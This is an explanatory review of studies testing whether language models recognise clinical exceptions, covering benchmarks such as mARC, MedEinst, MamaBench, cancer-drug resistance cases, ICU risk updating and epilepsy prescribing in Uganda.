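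Running a model repeatedly exposes only the errors that vary between runs, and a familiar cue can lead a model to the same mistake every time. Rebuilding a risk model on new samples has a similar limit, because every version can lack the same field. Some language models also hardly vary between runs. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) ran ten open models five times on 352 emergency cases. Seven of them never changed a patient's urgency level between runs, so their agreement could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

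A bigger change to the question may reveal more. Grok 4's score on mARC varied by 11 percentage points between runs when Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options, but by only 2 when the order was fixed. They also found, across a range of medical tests, that models tended to write more before wrong answers than before right ones, probably because harder questions lead to more reasoning. A long response might therefore be a warning sign too, but a model that has missed the decisive fact may treat the case as easy and answer briefly.

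### Exam questions and puzzles with one change

Researchers can also alter the answer options rather than the patient's details. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in standard medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". The questions still required the same medical reasoning, but the accuracy of leading models dropped sharply, in some cases by more than a third.

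A "none of the above" question tests something slightly different from noticing an exception, since no fact about the patient has changed. A model might recognise the right treatment in a list but be unable to rule out all the others, as many students would be. More reasoning does not clearly help. Warner and colleagues found that a higher effort setting improved the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on all but two of the medical tests they used, one of which consisted of "none of the above" questions.

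In 2025, Soffer and colleagues tested language models on altered versions of well-known puzzles. In one traditional puzzle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son, and the expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. When the researchers stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, some models still said that the surgeon was his mother. In another puzzle, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. When the researchers changed it so that the parents agreed, some models still advised doctors to overrule them. The altered puzzles closely resemble the mARC questions, but a handful of famous puzzles cannot show how often a model would make such a mistake with a patient.

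Later models also score lower on less familiar questions. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, lists scores on an existing medical exam with images and on its own extended version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the existing exam and 64.7% on the extended version, while Claude Opus 5 scored 79.8% and 64.1%. The leaderboard is undated, and the scores may be lower simply because the new questions are harder.

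### Matched pairs in MedEinst

mARC has no ordinary version of each question, so a wrong answer could come from the trap or from some unrelated weakness. A matched pair helps to separate the two. It consists of two nearly identical cases, one ordinary and one edited so that the correct answer changes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, published 5,383 such pairs in January 2026, covering 49 diseases. They built them in four steps:

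1. They took patients from DDXPlus, a large collection of simulated cases in which each patient has a list of possible diagnoses with probabilities. They kept those whose correct diagnosis and closest rival were less than half a percentage point apart.
2. A language model rewrote each record as the patient's own account.
3. A language model found the fact that best distinguished the correct diagnosis from the rival and replaced it with a fact typical of the rival. Everything else stayed the same.
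4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the edited case now pointed to the rival. The pair went into the test if at least two of them agreed.

Four physicians then reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96%.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast pulse and low oxygen, and has relatives who have had a collapsed lung. In the original case, the patient has also had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is a second one. The edited case replaces the patient's earlier collapsed lung with a blood clot in a deep vein, which changes the correct diagnosis to a clot in the lung.

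Chen and colleagues report three numbers for each model. Baseline accuracy is the share of original cases the model solved, and robust accuracy is the share of pairs in which it solved both the original and the edited case. The bias trap rate is how often a model that solved the original case gave the same diagnosis for the edited one. This rate was 51.87% for GPT-5, 60.90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.98% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

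The models also got some of the remaining edited cases wrong. GPT-5 solved the original case in 54.30% of pairs and both cases in 15.78%. Among the pairs whose original it solved, it therefore also solved about 29% of the edited cases (15.78/54.30). It kept the old diagnosis in about 52% and named a third disease in the other 19% or so. The same calculation works for the other models.

| Model (January 2026) | Originals solved | Kept the old diagnosis | Solved the edited case | Gave a third answer |
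|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B (a small medical model) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

The last three columns are shares of the pairs whose original the model solved.

Chen and colleagues also examined the models' errors. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the decisive fact. In the rest, the reasoning mentioned the fact but did not analyse it enough, or explained it away to keep the diagnosis it already favoured. GPT-5 itself did most of the work of classifying these errors, and human experts checked a sample.

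### Why the two tests disagree

In the same month, the best models matched physicians on one test and missed most of the exceptions on the other. Several differences between the tests could each explain part of the gap.

Each mARC question offers a few options, one of which is correct, while MedEinst has 49 possible diagnoses. About half of the mARC questions also let the model ask for more information, which is the right answer for the patient with no brain. MedEinst requires a diagnosis, even though a doctor who saw the 22-year-old smoker would order a scan, since both a collapsed lung and a clot are dangerous and either could explain his symptoms. Shidara and colleagues also ran the models at the highest effort settings, whereas Chen and colleagues used a plain instruction to reason step by step.

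The decisive facts also differ in strength. Having no brain makes a brain bleed impossible, but a past clot in a vein only makes a clot in the lung more likely. A model might consider a collapsed lung four times as likely as a clot in the lung before it reads about the past clot. If that history is three times as common among patients with a clot in the lung as among those with a collapsed lung, the odds are still 4 to 3 in favour of a collapsed lung, and the model would be right to keep its original diagnosis. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing patients for whom the two diagnoses were almost equally likely. But they took those probabilities from a simulation, and a model that has learned from real medicine may start from different odds.

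The family history of collapsed lung adds to the ambiguity. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) found that a disease named in the family history can strongly influence a model. When the researchers deleted a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, from one case, the diagnosis lost much of its lead in Qwen's scores, and BioMistral switched to a different diagnosis. MedEinst left this kind of cue in its sample case and marked the model wrong for following it.

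The near-ties also help explain why even GPT-5 solved only 54% of the originals. In tests reported by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, all 21 models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. If many of MedEinst's originals are close to a coin toss, some of a model's correct answers are lucky guesses, and failing the edited version of those cases is weak evidence of rigid thinking.

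The physicians approved 96% of the pairs they reviewed, which is evidence that most of the edits make sense. But they were judging whether a stated diagnosis fitted the case, which is easier than finding the diagnosis unprompted. GPT-5 also judged stated diagnoses as part of the panel that approved the edited cases, and it then solved only 29% of the edited cases whose originals it had solved.

### Pairs written by doctors

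For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), a three-person medical team wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, childbirth and children's illnesses, without using simulated patients. In July 2026, among the pairs whose original case each model had solved, GPT-5.4 got 25.6% of the edited cases wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 25.8% wrong. Like MedEinst, the paper calls its measure the "bias trap rate", but it counts every error on the edited case, including answers that are correct for neither case. The comparable figure for GPT-5 on MedEinst is therefore about 71%, not 52%. The newer models and the clearer cases could both have contributed to the lower error rates.

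Some of these failures probably have nothing to do with the familiar diagnosis. Adewuyi and colleagues give full counts for GPT-4o, an older model, which they allowed to look up reference texts. It solved 155 of the original cases and failed 61 (39%) of their edited versions. It missed the other 62 originals and failed 26 (42%) of their edited versions. If the features shared by the two versions were leading it to the old diagnosis, it should have failed more often on edited cases whose originals it had solved. It did not, so most of the 39% looks like an ordinary error rate on cases somewhat harder than the originals.

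The look-up system tended to find the same texts for both cases in a pair, because it searched for texts that resembled the whole case and the two cases were nearly identical. Adewuyi and colleagues built a version that lists the facts in a case, checks which ones the retrieved texts don't cover, and searches again for how each of those would change the treatment. It also instructs the model to account for every finding. With this version, Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate fell from 25.8% to 20.3%, or from about 46 pairs to 36. In tests on GPT-4o, checking for uncovered facts made no difference unless the system also searched for them.

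### Whether stronger models are easier to trap

Chen and colleagues conclude from MedEinst that stronger models are more susceptible to the Einstellung effect. They argue that a model that has learned the usual patterns very well becomes overconfident in them and filters out evidence that does not fit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, solved far more of the original cases than Lingshu-7B but kept the old diagnosis much more often on the altered ones.

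The bias trap rate is a poor measure for this comparison because a model can lower it by giving worse answers. A model that named one of the 49 diseases at random would repeat the old diagnosis only about 2% of the time and would look almost immune. Lingshu-7B kept the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5 did, but it also solved fewer of the edited cases (21% against 29%). In 42% of the edited cases, Lingshu-7B gave neither the old diagnosis nor the correct one.

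Across the 15 models that Chen and colleagues tested without an agent framework, baseline accuracy has a correlation of about 0.5 with keeping the old diagnosis and about 0.4 with solving the edited case. Stronger models tended to do both more often, while weaker ones more often gave a diagnosis that was neither the old one nor the correct new one. Both correlations are uncertain with only 15 models. Each model's rates also cover a different set of pairs, depending on which original cases it solved.

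Other tests found the opposite. On mARC, the stronger reasoning models fell into fewer traps than the weaker ones. On MamaBench, GLM-5 solved 55% of the original cases and had a failure rate of 50%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 77% and 82% and had failure rates of about 26%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on MedEinst show that a model can be much better at ordinary diagnosis without being much better at exceptions, but there is little evidence that strength itself makes models easier to trap.

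A similar calculation changes the picture of the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose. Their ECR-Agent makes a language model work through a case in stages. The model names five candidate diagnoses and separately lists which findings are present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches the medical literature for facts that would distinguish the candidates, and asks of each candidate which expected findings are missing. Each diagnosis d receives a score,

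S(d) = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × missing findings,

where the w's are weights. The model considers these scores along with its first impression and similar past cases before it decides. The past cases come from 853 training examples, on which GPT-5 acted as a critic and corrected the agent's mistakes.

Using Qwen3-32B, the agent doubled robust accuracy from 12% to 24%. Most of this gain came from better ordinary diagnosis, since baseline accuracy rose from 40% to 69%. When the agent solved the original case in a pair, it also solved the edited case 35% of the time, up only from 29%. Staged reasoning without the stored cases reached 36% on the same measure. The agent therefore seems to have learned about the diseases in DDXPlus from the stored cases, rather than how to notice that a patient is an exception.

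### Mutations that stop a drug from working

Cancer medicine has real exceptions to general treatment rules. Doctors choose some cancer drugs by which gene is mutated in the tumour, but a particular mutation in the same gene can make the tumour resistant. For example, imatinib targets the protein made by the gene ABL1 but does not work against tumours with the ABL1 mutation T315I. A model that has only learned to associate ABL1 with imatinib would still recommend the drug for these tumours.

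Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, tested ten models on 1,464 such cases from five expert-maintained databases. Each case named a cancer, a mutation and a proposed drug. The model could strongly recommend the drug, suggest considering it, say that the evidence was insufficient, or advise against it. The first two answers counted as endorsing the drug. For comparison, they used cases in which the mutation makes the tumour sensitive to the drug.

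In results published in November 2026, Qwen 2.5 7B endorsed the drug in 81% of resistant cases and 82% of sensitive cases, so it was agreeing with most proposals whether or not the case was resistant. Without the sensitive cases for comparison, the 81% would look like a dangerous failure to notice resistance. Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore compared resistant and sensitive cases that involved the same gene and equally strong evidence, and calculated how much more often each model endorsed the drug in the sensitive ones.

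| Model (November 2026) | Endorsed, resistant tumour | Endorsed, sensitive tumour | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24% | 70% | 40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 69% | 36 points |
| o4-mini | 22% | 62% | 29 points |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 80% | 17 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 82% | −2 points |

These figures come from CIViC, the main database in the study. GPT-5 had a matched difference of 39 points, slightly below Claude Opus 5's. Newer models were generally better at telling the two kinds of mutation apart, which is further evidence against the idea that stronger models are easier to trap. But GPT-5 strongly recommended a drug in 12% of resistant cases, twice as often as GPT-4o, which was more likely to suggest only considering the drug.

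Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among experts. A second database, OncoKB, included assessments of 175 of CIViC's 312 resistant cases and confirmed resistance in only 41. On those 41, four of the models each endorsed the drug at most once, so the models' performance looks much better where the exception is well established. No doctors answered the same cases, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. The matched difference is exploratory because Ashrafi and Daneshjou chose it after their planned test gave weak results.

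In a separate question, they asked seven of the models whether each mutation was associated with resistance to the drug. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered yes in 88.5% of the resistant cases, more often than any other model, yet it had endorsed the drug in 72% of them. Claude Opus 5 was more consistent, endorsing the drug in 10% of the cases where it said the mutation caused resistance and 59% of those where it said it did not know. So a model can have the relevant fact available and still fail to use it, as GPT-5 did when it mentioned the decisive finding in a MedEinst case and then explained it away.

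Most of the models Ashrafi and Daneshjou tested apparently followed whatever conclusion they were told they had reached. When GPT-4o-mini's own conclusion about resistance was quoted back to it before it was asked for a recommendation, its endorsement rate fell from 72% to 2%. Ashrafi and Daneshjou then took cases in which the models had correctly identified resistance and told the models they had concluded the opposite. GPT-4o's endorsement rate for these drugs rose from 60% to 95%, while Claude Opus 5's rose only from 10% to 18%. A doctor who prompts a model with a mistaken summary of the case could therefore cause it to disregard an exception it had already recognised.

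## Language models, published findings and real records

To recognise an exception, a model needs to know the general rule and which cases it covers. mARC and MedEinst largely assume the model has that knowledge and give it the decisive fact. When a doctor asks about a real patient, the model has to recall a finding together with its limits, then pick out the relevant facts from a record not written as a test.

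### Whether models know population rates

A 45-year-old woman who is always tired might ask a chatbot how likely a non-smoker of her age and weight is to have diabetes. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models know such rates. They wrote 169 tasks based on ten large US surveys and official datasets, covering health, income, education, drug use and crime. Some tasks involve one characteristic, such as age in a question about marijuana use, and others combine up to five.

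They obtained the models' estimates in two ways. First, they asked a question such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and took the probability the model assigned to "yes" as its estimate of the rate. Second, they asked for the probability directly. With one characteristic, the best average score was 22 out of 100 by the first method and 41 by the second. With several characteristics, it was 17 and 33. The first method seems unfair, because a model that could correctly give the rate as 25% could still answer "no" every time, since "no" is more likely to be right.

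The score compares the model's average error with that of an ignorant answer:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error ÷ ignorant answer's error),

with a minimum of zero. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ignorant answer can be 50% for everyone, or 0% for everyone if the outcome is uncommon. Suppose 5% of one group have diabetes and 15% of another, equally large group do. Answering 0% for both gives an average error of 10 points and a score of zero. Answering 10% for both halves the error and scores 50. A model that answers 10% and 25% is off by 7.5 points on average and scores only 25, although it knows which group has more diabetes.

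On 63 of the tasks with several characteristics, giving everyone the true population average would have scored 46, and no model scored much higher. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did best. Plečko and colleagues conclude that models lack robust knowledge of real populations, which is fair as a statement about the rates themselves. But the models may still rank groups correctly, as the Framingham score did in China while greatly overstating the risk. The benchmark dates from November 2025, and newer models may do better. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on the 11 tasks where the model had scored zero without it. An analyst who needs a city's age distribution for a transport formula should therefore look it up rather than rely on a model's memory.

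### Summaries that drop a study's limits

A small change of wording can make a finding sound more general than it is. In one trial, a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B generated a sentence describing the drug as an effective and safe option for young people with the disease, without mentioning the dose, the 26 weeks or the comparison with a placebo.

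Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a text's conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of these things:

- It described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It stated a result in the present tense, whereas the past tense would tie it to the people studied.
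- It recommended an action.

Of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee measured overgeneralisation by subtracting the 20 originals from these counts. For the three worst models, the excess ranged from 26% (DeepSeek, plain request) to 73% (Llama, told to avoid inaccuracies). Across all the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although it seems to have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test that explanation. Lowering the temperature,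 which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76%.

They also compared three of the models with human experts who had summarised the same 100 clinical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If 40% of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, for example, that odds ratio would put the models at about 76%, which is about twice as often, not five times. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. But they were written by experts for other experts, and summaries from a university press office might have overgeneralised more.

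Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were justified. "The drug reduces pain" may be as well supported as "the drug reduced pain" if ten other trials found the same effect. Their study therefore shows that models removed limits, not that the resulting claims were false. Even so, if a summary omits a trial's limits, Ruth's doctor can't use it to check whether Ruth falls outside them. The last tests were in March 2025, so the results do not cover later models.

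### Applying an effect to an older patient

Some tests supply the data, so the model does not have to rely on memory. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked ten models causal questions about simulated datasets. One task in their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, concerns a drug whose effect on blood pressure differs between people aged 30 to 50 and those aged 50 to 70. The data list each person's age, frailty, dose and fall in blood pressure. The model either reads the raw data or, after seeing ten rows, writes code to analyse the rest and interprets the output.

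For full marks, an answer must:

- analyse the two age groups separately;
- relate the fall in blood pressure to both dose and frailty within each group, and justify doing so;
- use the results that fit the individual's age, for example 65;
- explain how frailty distorts the apparent effect of the dose in older people;
- point out that a precise estimate requires the person's frailty, and ask for anything else that is missing.

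The models averaged 20% when they read the data directly and 21% when they wrote code. The best score was 29%, by o4-mini without code. In a related task, the models had to judge whether an educational programme works equally well in two populations. Writing code raised the average on this task from 18% to 30%, and o4-mini reached 69%. So the strongest models could often show that an effect differed between groups, but they scored poorly at working out what this meant for one person.

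The low scores partly reflect the marking. The harder versions of each question contain few hints, so a model can lose marks for leaving out something it wasn't asked for. Du and colleagues also limited all models to 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words, which is tight for a five-part answer. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its marks in this category differed from those of three statistics students by an average of only 5% of the maximum. The task is also easier than the New York official's, because the data include outcomes for both age groups, so no transport formula is needed.

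In a smaller demonstration, Du and colleagues showed how a familiar association can override the data. They gave three models records of people who consumed a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", and varied whether the drink was actually good or bad for health. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name in all four combinations of name and effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, which is no better than chance.

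### Revising a risk estimate in intensive care

A hospital might ask a model about the same patient several times a day and include the model's last answer in the next prompt. Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied the effect of this in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the records of 2,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, half of whom later went on a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, the model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within the next day. At each point after the first, it made two estimates, one from the patient's current state alone and one with its previous assessment added.

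For Qwen3-8B, the small open model Zeng and Zhang studied most closely, adding the earlier assessment made the estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error also rose in the seven other models they tried, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer. They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B predicted which patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure.

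These figures are weaker evidence of bad updating than they look. Adding the earlier assessment raised the estimated risk by 9.5 percentage points on average. At least half of the estimates were for patients who did not go on a ventilator in the next day, and any upward shift makes those estimates worse. A model that simply became more pessimistic about everyone could therefore produce much the same result. Qwen3-8B was also very poor at the task to begin with. Its AUC was 0.545, barely better than guessing, and its average squared error was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

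In a second experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the earlier estimate they supplied. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points. The earlier estimate should have made little difference, because the model already had a summary of the measurements from the previous 24 hours, which covered the patient's whole stay so far. Ashrafi and Daneshjou found something similar when they gave models a false conclusion about a cancer drug and told them it was their own. In both experiments, a mistake in the prompt carried over into the next answer.

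Zeng and Zhang also edited the new measurements so that the patient's breathing got better or worse. The model nearly always moved its estimate in the right direction, and moved it further when the change was larger. But a strong deterioration raised the estimate by 45 points on average, while a matching improvement lowered it by only 26. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. When they divided each change by the room available, the imbalance remained for moderate and strong changes. A model like this might be slow to lower its estimate when a patient is recovering. But the edited patients have no outcomes, so nobody knows how large either revision should have been.

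Telling the model to consider the current evidence first, or warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong, reduced that assessment's influence by less than 1.5 points. Neither instruction improved accuracy, and the warning slightly reduced it. Zeng and Zhang then tried a rule that used the earlier assessment only if it moved the estimate in the same direction as clear changes in the patient's breathing. This excluded most of the harmful revisions, but it kept the earlier assessment in under 6% of cases and was no more accurate on average than ignoring it.

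### Script concordance tests

Medical educators already use script concordance tests to measure how new information changes a judgement. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains that students first read a short case and a hypothesis, such as a possible diagnosis. They then receive a new fact and rate on a scale how it affects the hypothesis. Their marks depend on how closely they agree with a panel of experts.

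Suppose a man has chest pain, the hypothesis is a heart attack, and the new fact is that pressing on his chest makes the pain worse. On a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2. Under the usual scoring, −1 earns full marks, 0 earns half a mark, and −2 earns a sixth. So the test allows for more than one reasonable answer, unlike mARC and MedEinst.

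McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such questions from ten sources to test language models. According to PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the questions cover diagnosis and treatment in several specialties. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often did worse than senior residents (doctors near the end of their specialist training) because they were overconfident. On this scale, an overconfident model would choose −2 or +2 too often and lose marks whenever the experts preferred a smaller change. If that happened here, the models revised too much, whereas on MedEinst they mostly revised too little. Simply making a model more responsive to new facts could then improve its results on MedEinst but worsen them on this test.

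Other comparisons have favoured the models. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* describes a study in which an advanced model outperformed physicians on various reasoning tasks. Performance seems to depend on how much information the model has about the patient. The 21 models that Mass General Brigham tested usually reached the right diagnosis with full information, but they were worse at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking, which is often when doctors have to decide what to find out next.

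### Prescribing for epilepsy in Uganda

Sometimes the missing fact concerns the clinic rather than the patient. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used clinic notes on two groups of Ugandan patients, of 332 and 367, nearly all of them children. A language model read what the doctor knew before prescribing and proposed three possible combinations of seizure drugs. Rajesh and colleagues counted the model as correct on a visit if one of the three exactly matched the doctor's prescription.

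Two neurologists reviewed the model's reasoning for 60 visits. They found that it recommended drugs with limited local access and underused drugs that the national formulary supplies. One suggested that clinics tell the model which drugs are available before each visit. The model also treated old prescriptions as current. When a patient on treatment had new seizures, it attributed them to drug failure and left out infection as a possible trigger. Drug failure is often a sound assumption in such cases, but it can be wrong when the patient has an infection.

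Language models can account for local conditions. In the Kenyan study *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, the best model, o3, was rated 4.86 on average for considering regional, cultural and resource-specific factors, compared with 4.33 for clinicians. The study used written cases, which may have made the local constraints easier to see than a doctor's notes do.

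To teach the model local practice, Rajesh and colleagues built a system called MANANA, which learns from the records of 50 patients without retraining the model. One copy of the model proposes prescriptions, and another compares them with the doctor's and writes down a possible lesson. A third adds lessons to the system's instructions if they recur across visits. At first visits in the first group, one of the three proposals matched the doctor's choice 77% of the time, compared with 37% for a basic prompt and 66% for a prompt that clinicians had helped to write.

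The system did better at later visits, but those are easier because doctors usually continue the same drugs (at 85% of later visits in the first group and 77% in the second). When the doctor changed the prescription, the system matched the new one only 39% of the time in the first group and 56% in the second. The system also learns only from recurring lessons, so an exception seen once never enters the instructions. MANANA largely replaces a Western rule with a Ugandan one, so it needs another way to handle patients who fit neither.

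The system keeps several earlier versions of its instructions, runs the model with each, and gives more weight to versions that did well on a separate set of patients. Confidence is high if most of the weight falls on one prescription. If the versions disagree, the system defers, and a specialist should review the case.

| Visits the system handles itself | First choice matches the doctor's, first group | First choice matches the doctor's, second group |
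|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

These figures imply that in the less confident half, the first choice matched the doctor's only about 50% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second. The system therefore sent specialists the visits where its first choice matched the doctor's least often, which is what a clinic with few specialists would want. But many of the confident cases are probably visits where the doctor continued the same drugs. All the versions also come from one model and the same 50 patients, so they can all make the same mistake. Rajesh and colleagues measured these results on past records and say that a clinic would have to fix its threshold in advance and keep checking it.

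### Two arguments for caution

*Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (2026), published in Nature Medicine, uses the term "contextual errors" for "outputs that appear plausible but miss critical patient or situational information", such as recommending a drug that the clinic cannot get. The article argues that developers cannot easily prevent such errors by retraining, prompting or adding a reference library for every new setting. It proposes "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the patient and the setting as it answers. This is a proposal for future systems rather than an experimental finding.

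A guideline-based answer can be wrong for a particular patient because of something in her record. Suppose Ruth takes amlodipine for her blood pressure and her ankles swell. A model that follows general advice on fluid retention might suggest a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water. That would be reasonable for many people with swollen ankles, but Ruth's medication list includes amlodipine, which often causes this swelling, so her doctor should first reconsider that prescription.

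Context switching could help Ruth, because the model has the list. It would not have helped the model in Uganda account for which drugs were in stock unless someone had recorded that. The proposal therefore seems more promising when a model has overlooked a fact than when it was never given the fact.

The other argument concerns zero-shot prediction, which means using a model for a forecast that nobody trained it to make. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), by Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah, discusses models that learn from millions of health records to generate plausible patient histories. To estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, such a model might generate 100 possible futures. If the patient returns in 60 of them, the estimated risk is 60%. The article argues that this is how often the event happens in a simulation,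 which may not match how often it happens among real patients.

With 100 simulated futures, the 60% estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points from chance alone. Generating 10,000 would reduce that to half a point, but the estimate would still be wrong if the model had been trained on data from hospitals that readmit patients twice as often. Bedi, Fries and Shah want developers to check calibration, test the models on different populations, and report results for rare events separately. They also want to know how often a model fails to complete a patient's timeline, and whether it relies on administrative data such as discharge codes.

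Their argument does not rule out a well-calibrated simulation, and researchers can check calibration as they would for any other risk score. Zeng and Zhang's study shows why they should, although it used text models rather than simulators. In that study, Qwen3-8B produced precise-looking risks for intensive care patients that were less accurate than answering 50% for everyone.

### When doctors disagree about the answer

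Whoever writes a test case decides which fact is decisive, so the case has a known answer. Real records contain problems that the writer might never think of, such as a drug that is hard to get or an old prescription that looks current. They also show how often such problems arise, but they don't come with an agreed answer. In the Ugandan study, the answer was whatever the doctor prescribed, which could depend on what the clinic had in stock. Intensive care records show what happened next, but even there, whether a patient goes on a ventilator is partly a doctor's decision.

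The neurologists' review in Uganda shows how much it can matter which answer counts as correct. Rajesh and colleagues deliberately included many patients for whom the model had failed to match the doctor (13 of 20). Yet the neurologists accepted the model's output in 104 of 120 judgements (87%). The model offered three options each time, which made its output fairly easy to accept, but many of the prescriptions counted as errors must still have seemed reasonable to a specialist.

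Doctors also disagree about how much a new fact should change a diagnosis. *ER-Reason* (2025) applied the script concordance format to real notes from an emergency department. Two experienced physicians rated each step independently and gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, though their ratings tended to rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for the final diagnosis. A third physician settled the disagreements to produce an official answer, so a model that departs from that answer may still agree with one of the first two physicians.

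Grading a model's answer is also difficult. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians marked models' answers against written criteria. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if agreement is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.81 for criteria about matching evidence to a case, but between 0.48 and 0.69 for criteria about applying that evidence. The physicians thus agreed least about how to apply a general finding to a particular patient, which is the step where an exception would have to show up.

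Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that medical AI relies too heavily on such opinions. Developers train most medical language models on publications and guidelines, and often test them against experts' answers. The only general medical models that Kaul and Khurshid found trained on real treatment outcomes were small and built entirely from health records. They want developers to use far more data on how patients fared after treatment, so that a model could eventually improve on the guidelines instead of repeating them.

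For the Ugandan patients, such data could show which drugs prevent more seizures on average, and whether the doctors' usual choices are good. For this reason, Rajesh and colleagues plan to predict seizures directly. But better averages would not show whether a doctor was right to make an exception for one child, because nobody can observe how that child would have done on the other drugs.

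## How to score whether a model notices an exception

To test whether a model notices exceptions, evaluators must first label each case as ordinary or exceptional. They cannot base the label on the patient's outcome, because a 12% ten-year risk of heart attack is compatible with both a heart attack and ten healthy years.

### Four sources of labels

A label is most secure when a fact about the patient rules out the usual answer regardless of anything else, as having no brain rules out a brain bleed. That fact doesn't establish which answer is right, so the question writer can still mark the wrong one as correct, as may have happened with the injured four-year-old in mARC. Facts this decisive are also uncommon in clinics, so a high score on these questions may not predict how well a model notices subtler exceptions.

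Expert agreement can provide labels for the subtler cases. For *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, five medical reviewers judged whether each of 130 combinations of findings had influenced a model's diagnosis in a clinically sensible way. All five agreed on 77% of them. Dropping the other 23% gives cleaner labels but removes the borderline cases, which probably include many of the hardest exceptions. Experts can also agree and be wrong. If nobody on a panel knows of an exception to a rule they all learned, they will label the exception as ordinary, and a model that notices it will lose a mark.

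A curated knowledge base can provide hundreds of labels, but a researcher who turns its entries into test questions may leave out a condition that changes an entry's meaning. Ashrafi and Daneshjou give two examples from cancer databases. A naive reading would rule out ponatinib for tumours with the ABL1 mutation T315I, which ponatinib treats. It would also rule out olaparib for BRCA1 mutations, which are the reason doctors prescribe it, because the entry concerned *secondary* mutations in that gene. A test built on these readings would mark a correct recommendation of either drug as wrong. Removing vague and conditional entries cut one database's resistant cases from 88 to 20 and another's from 226 to 113. Even after this cleaning, results depended on the database. Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in 24% of the resistant cases from CIViC but only 6% of those from the Cancer Genome Interpreter,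 and o4-mini did so in 22% and 2%.

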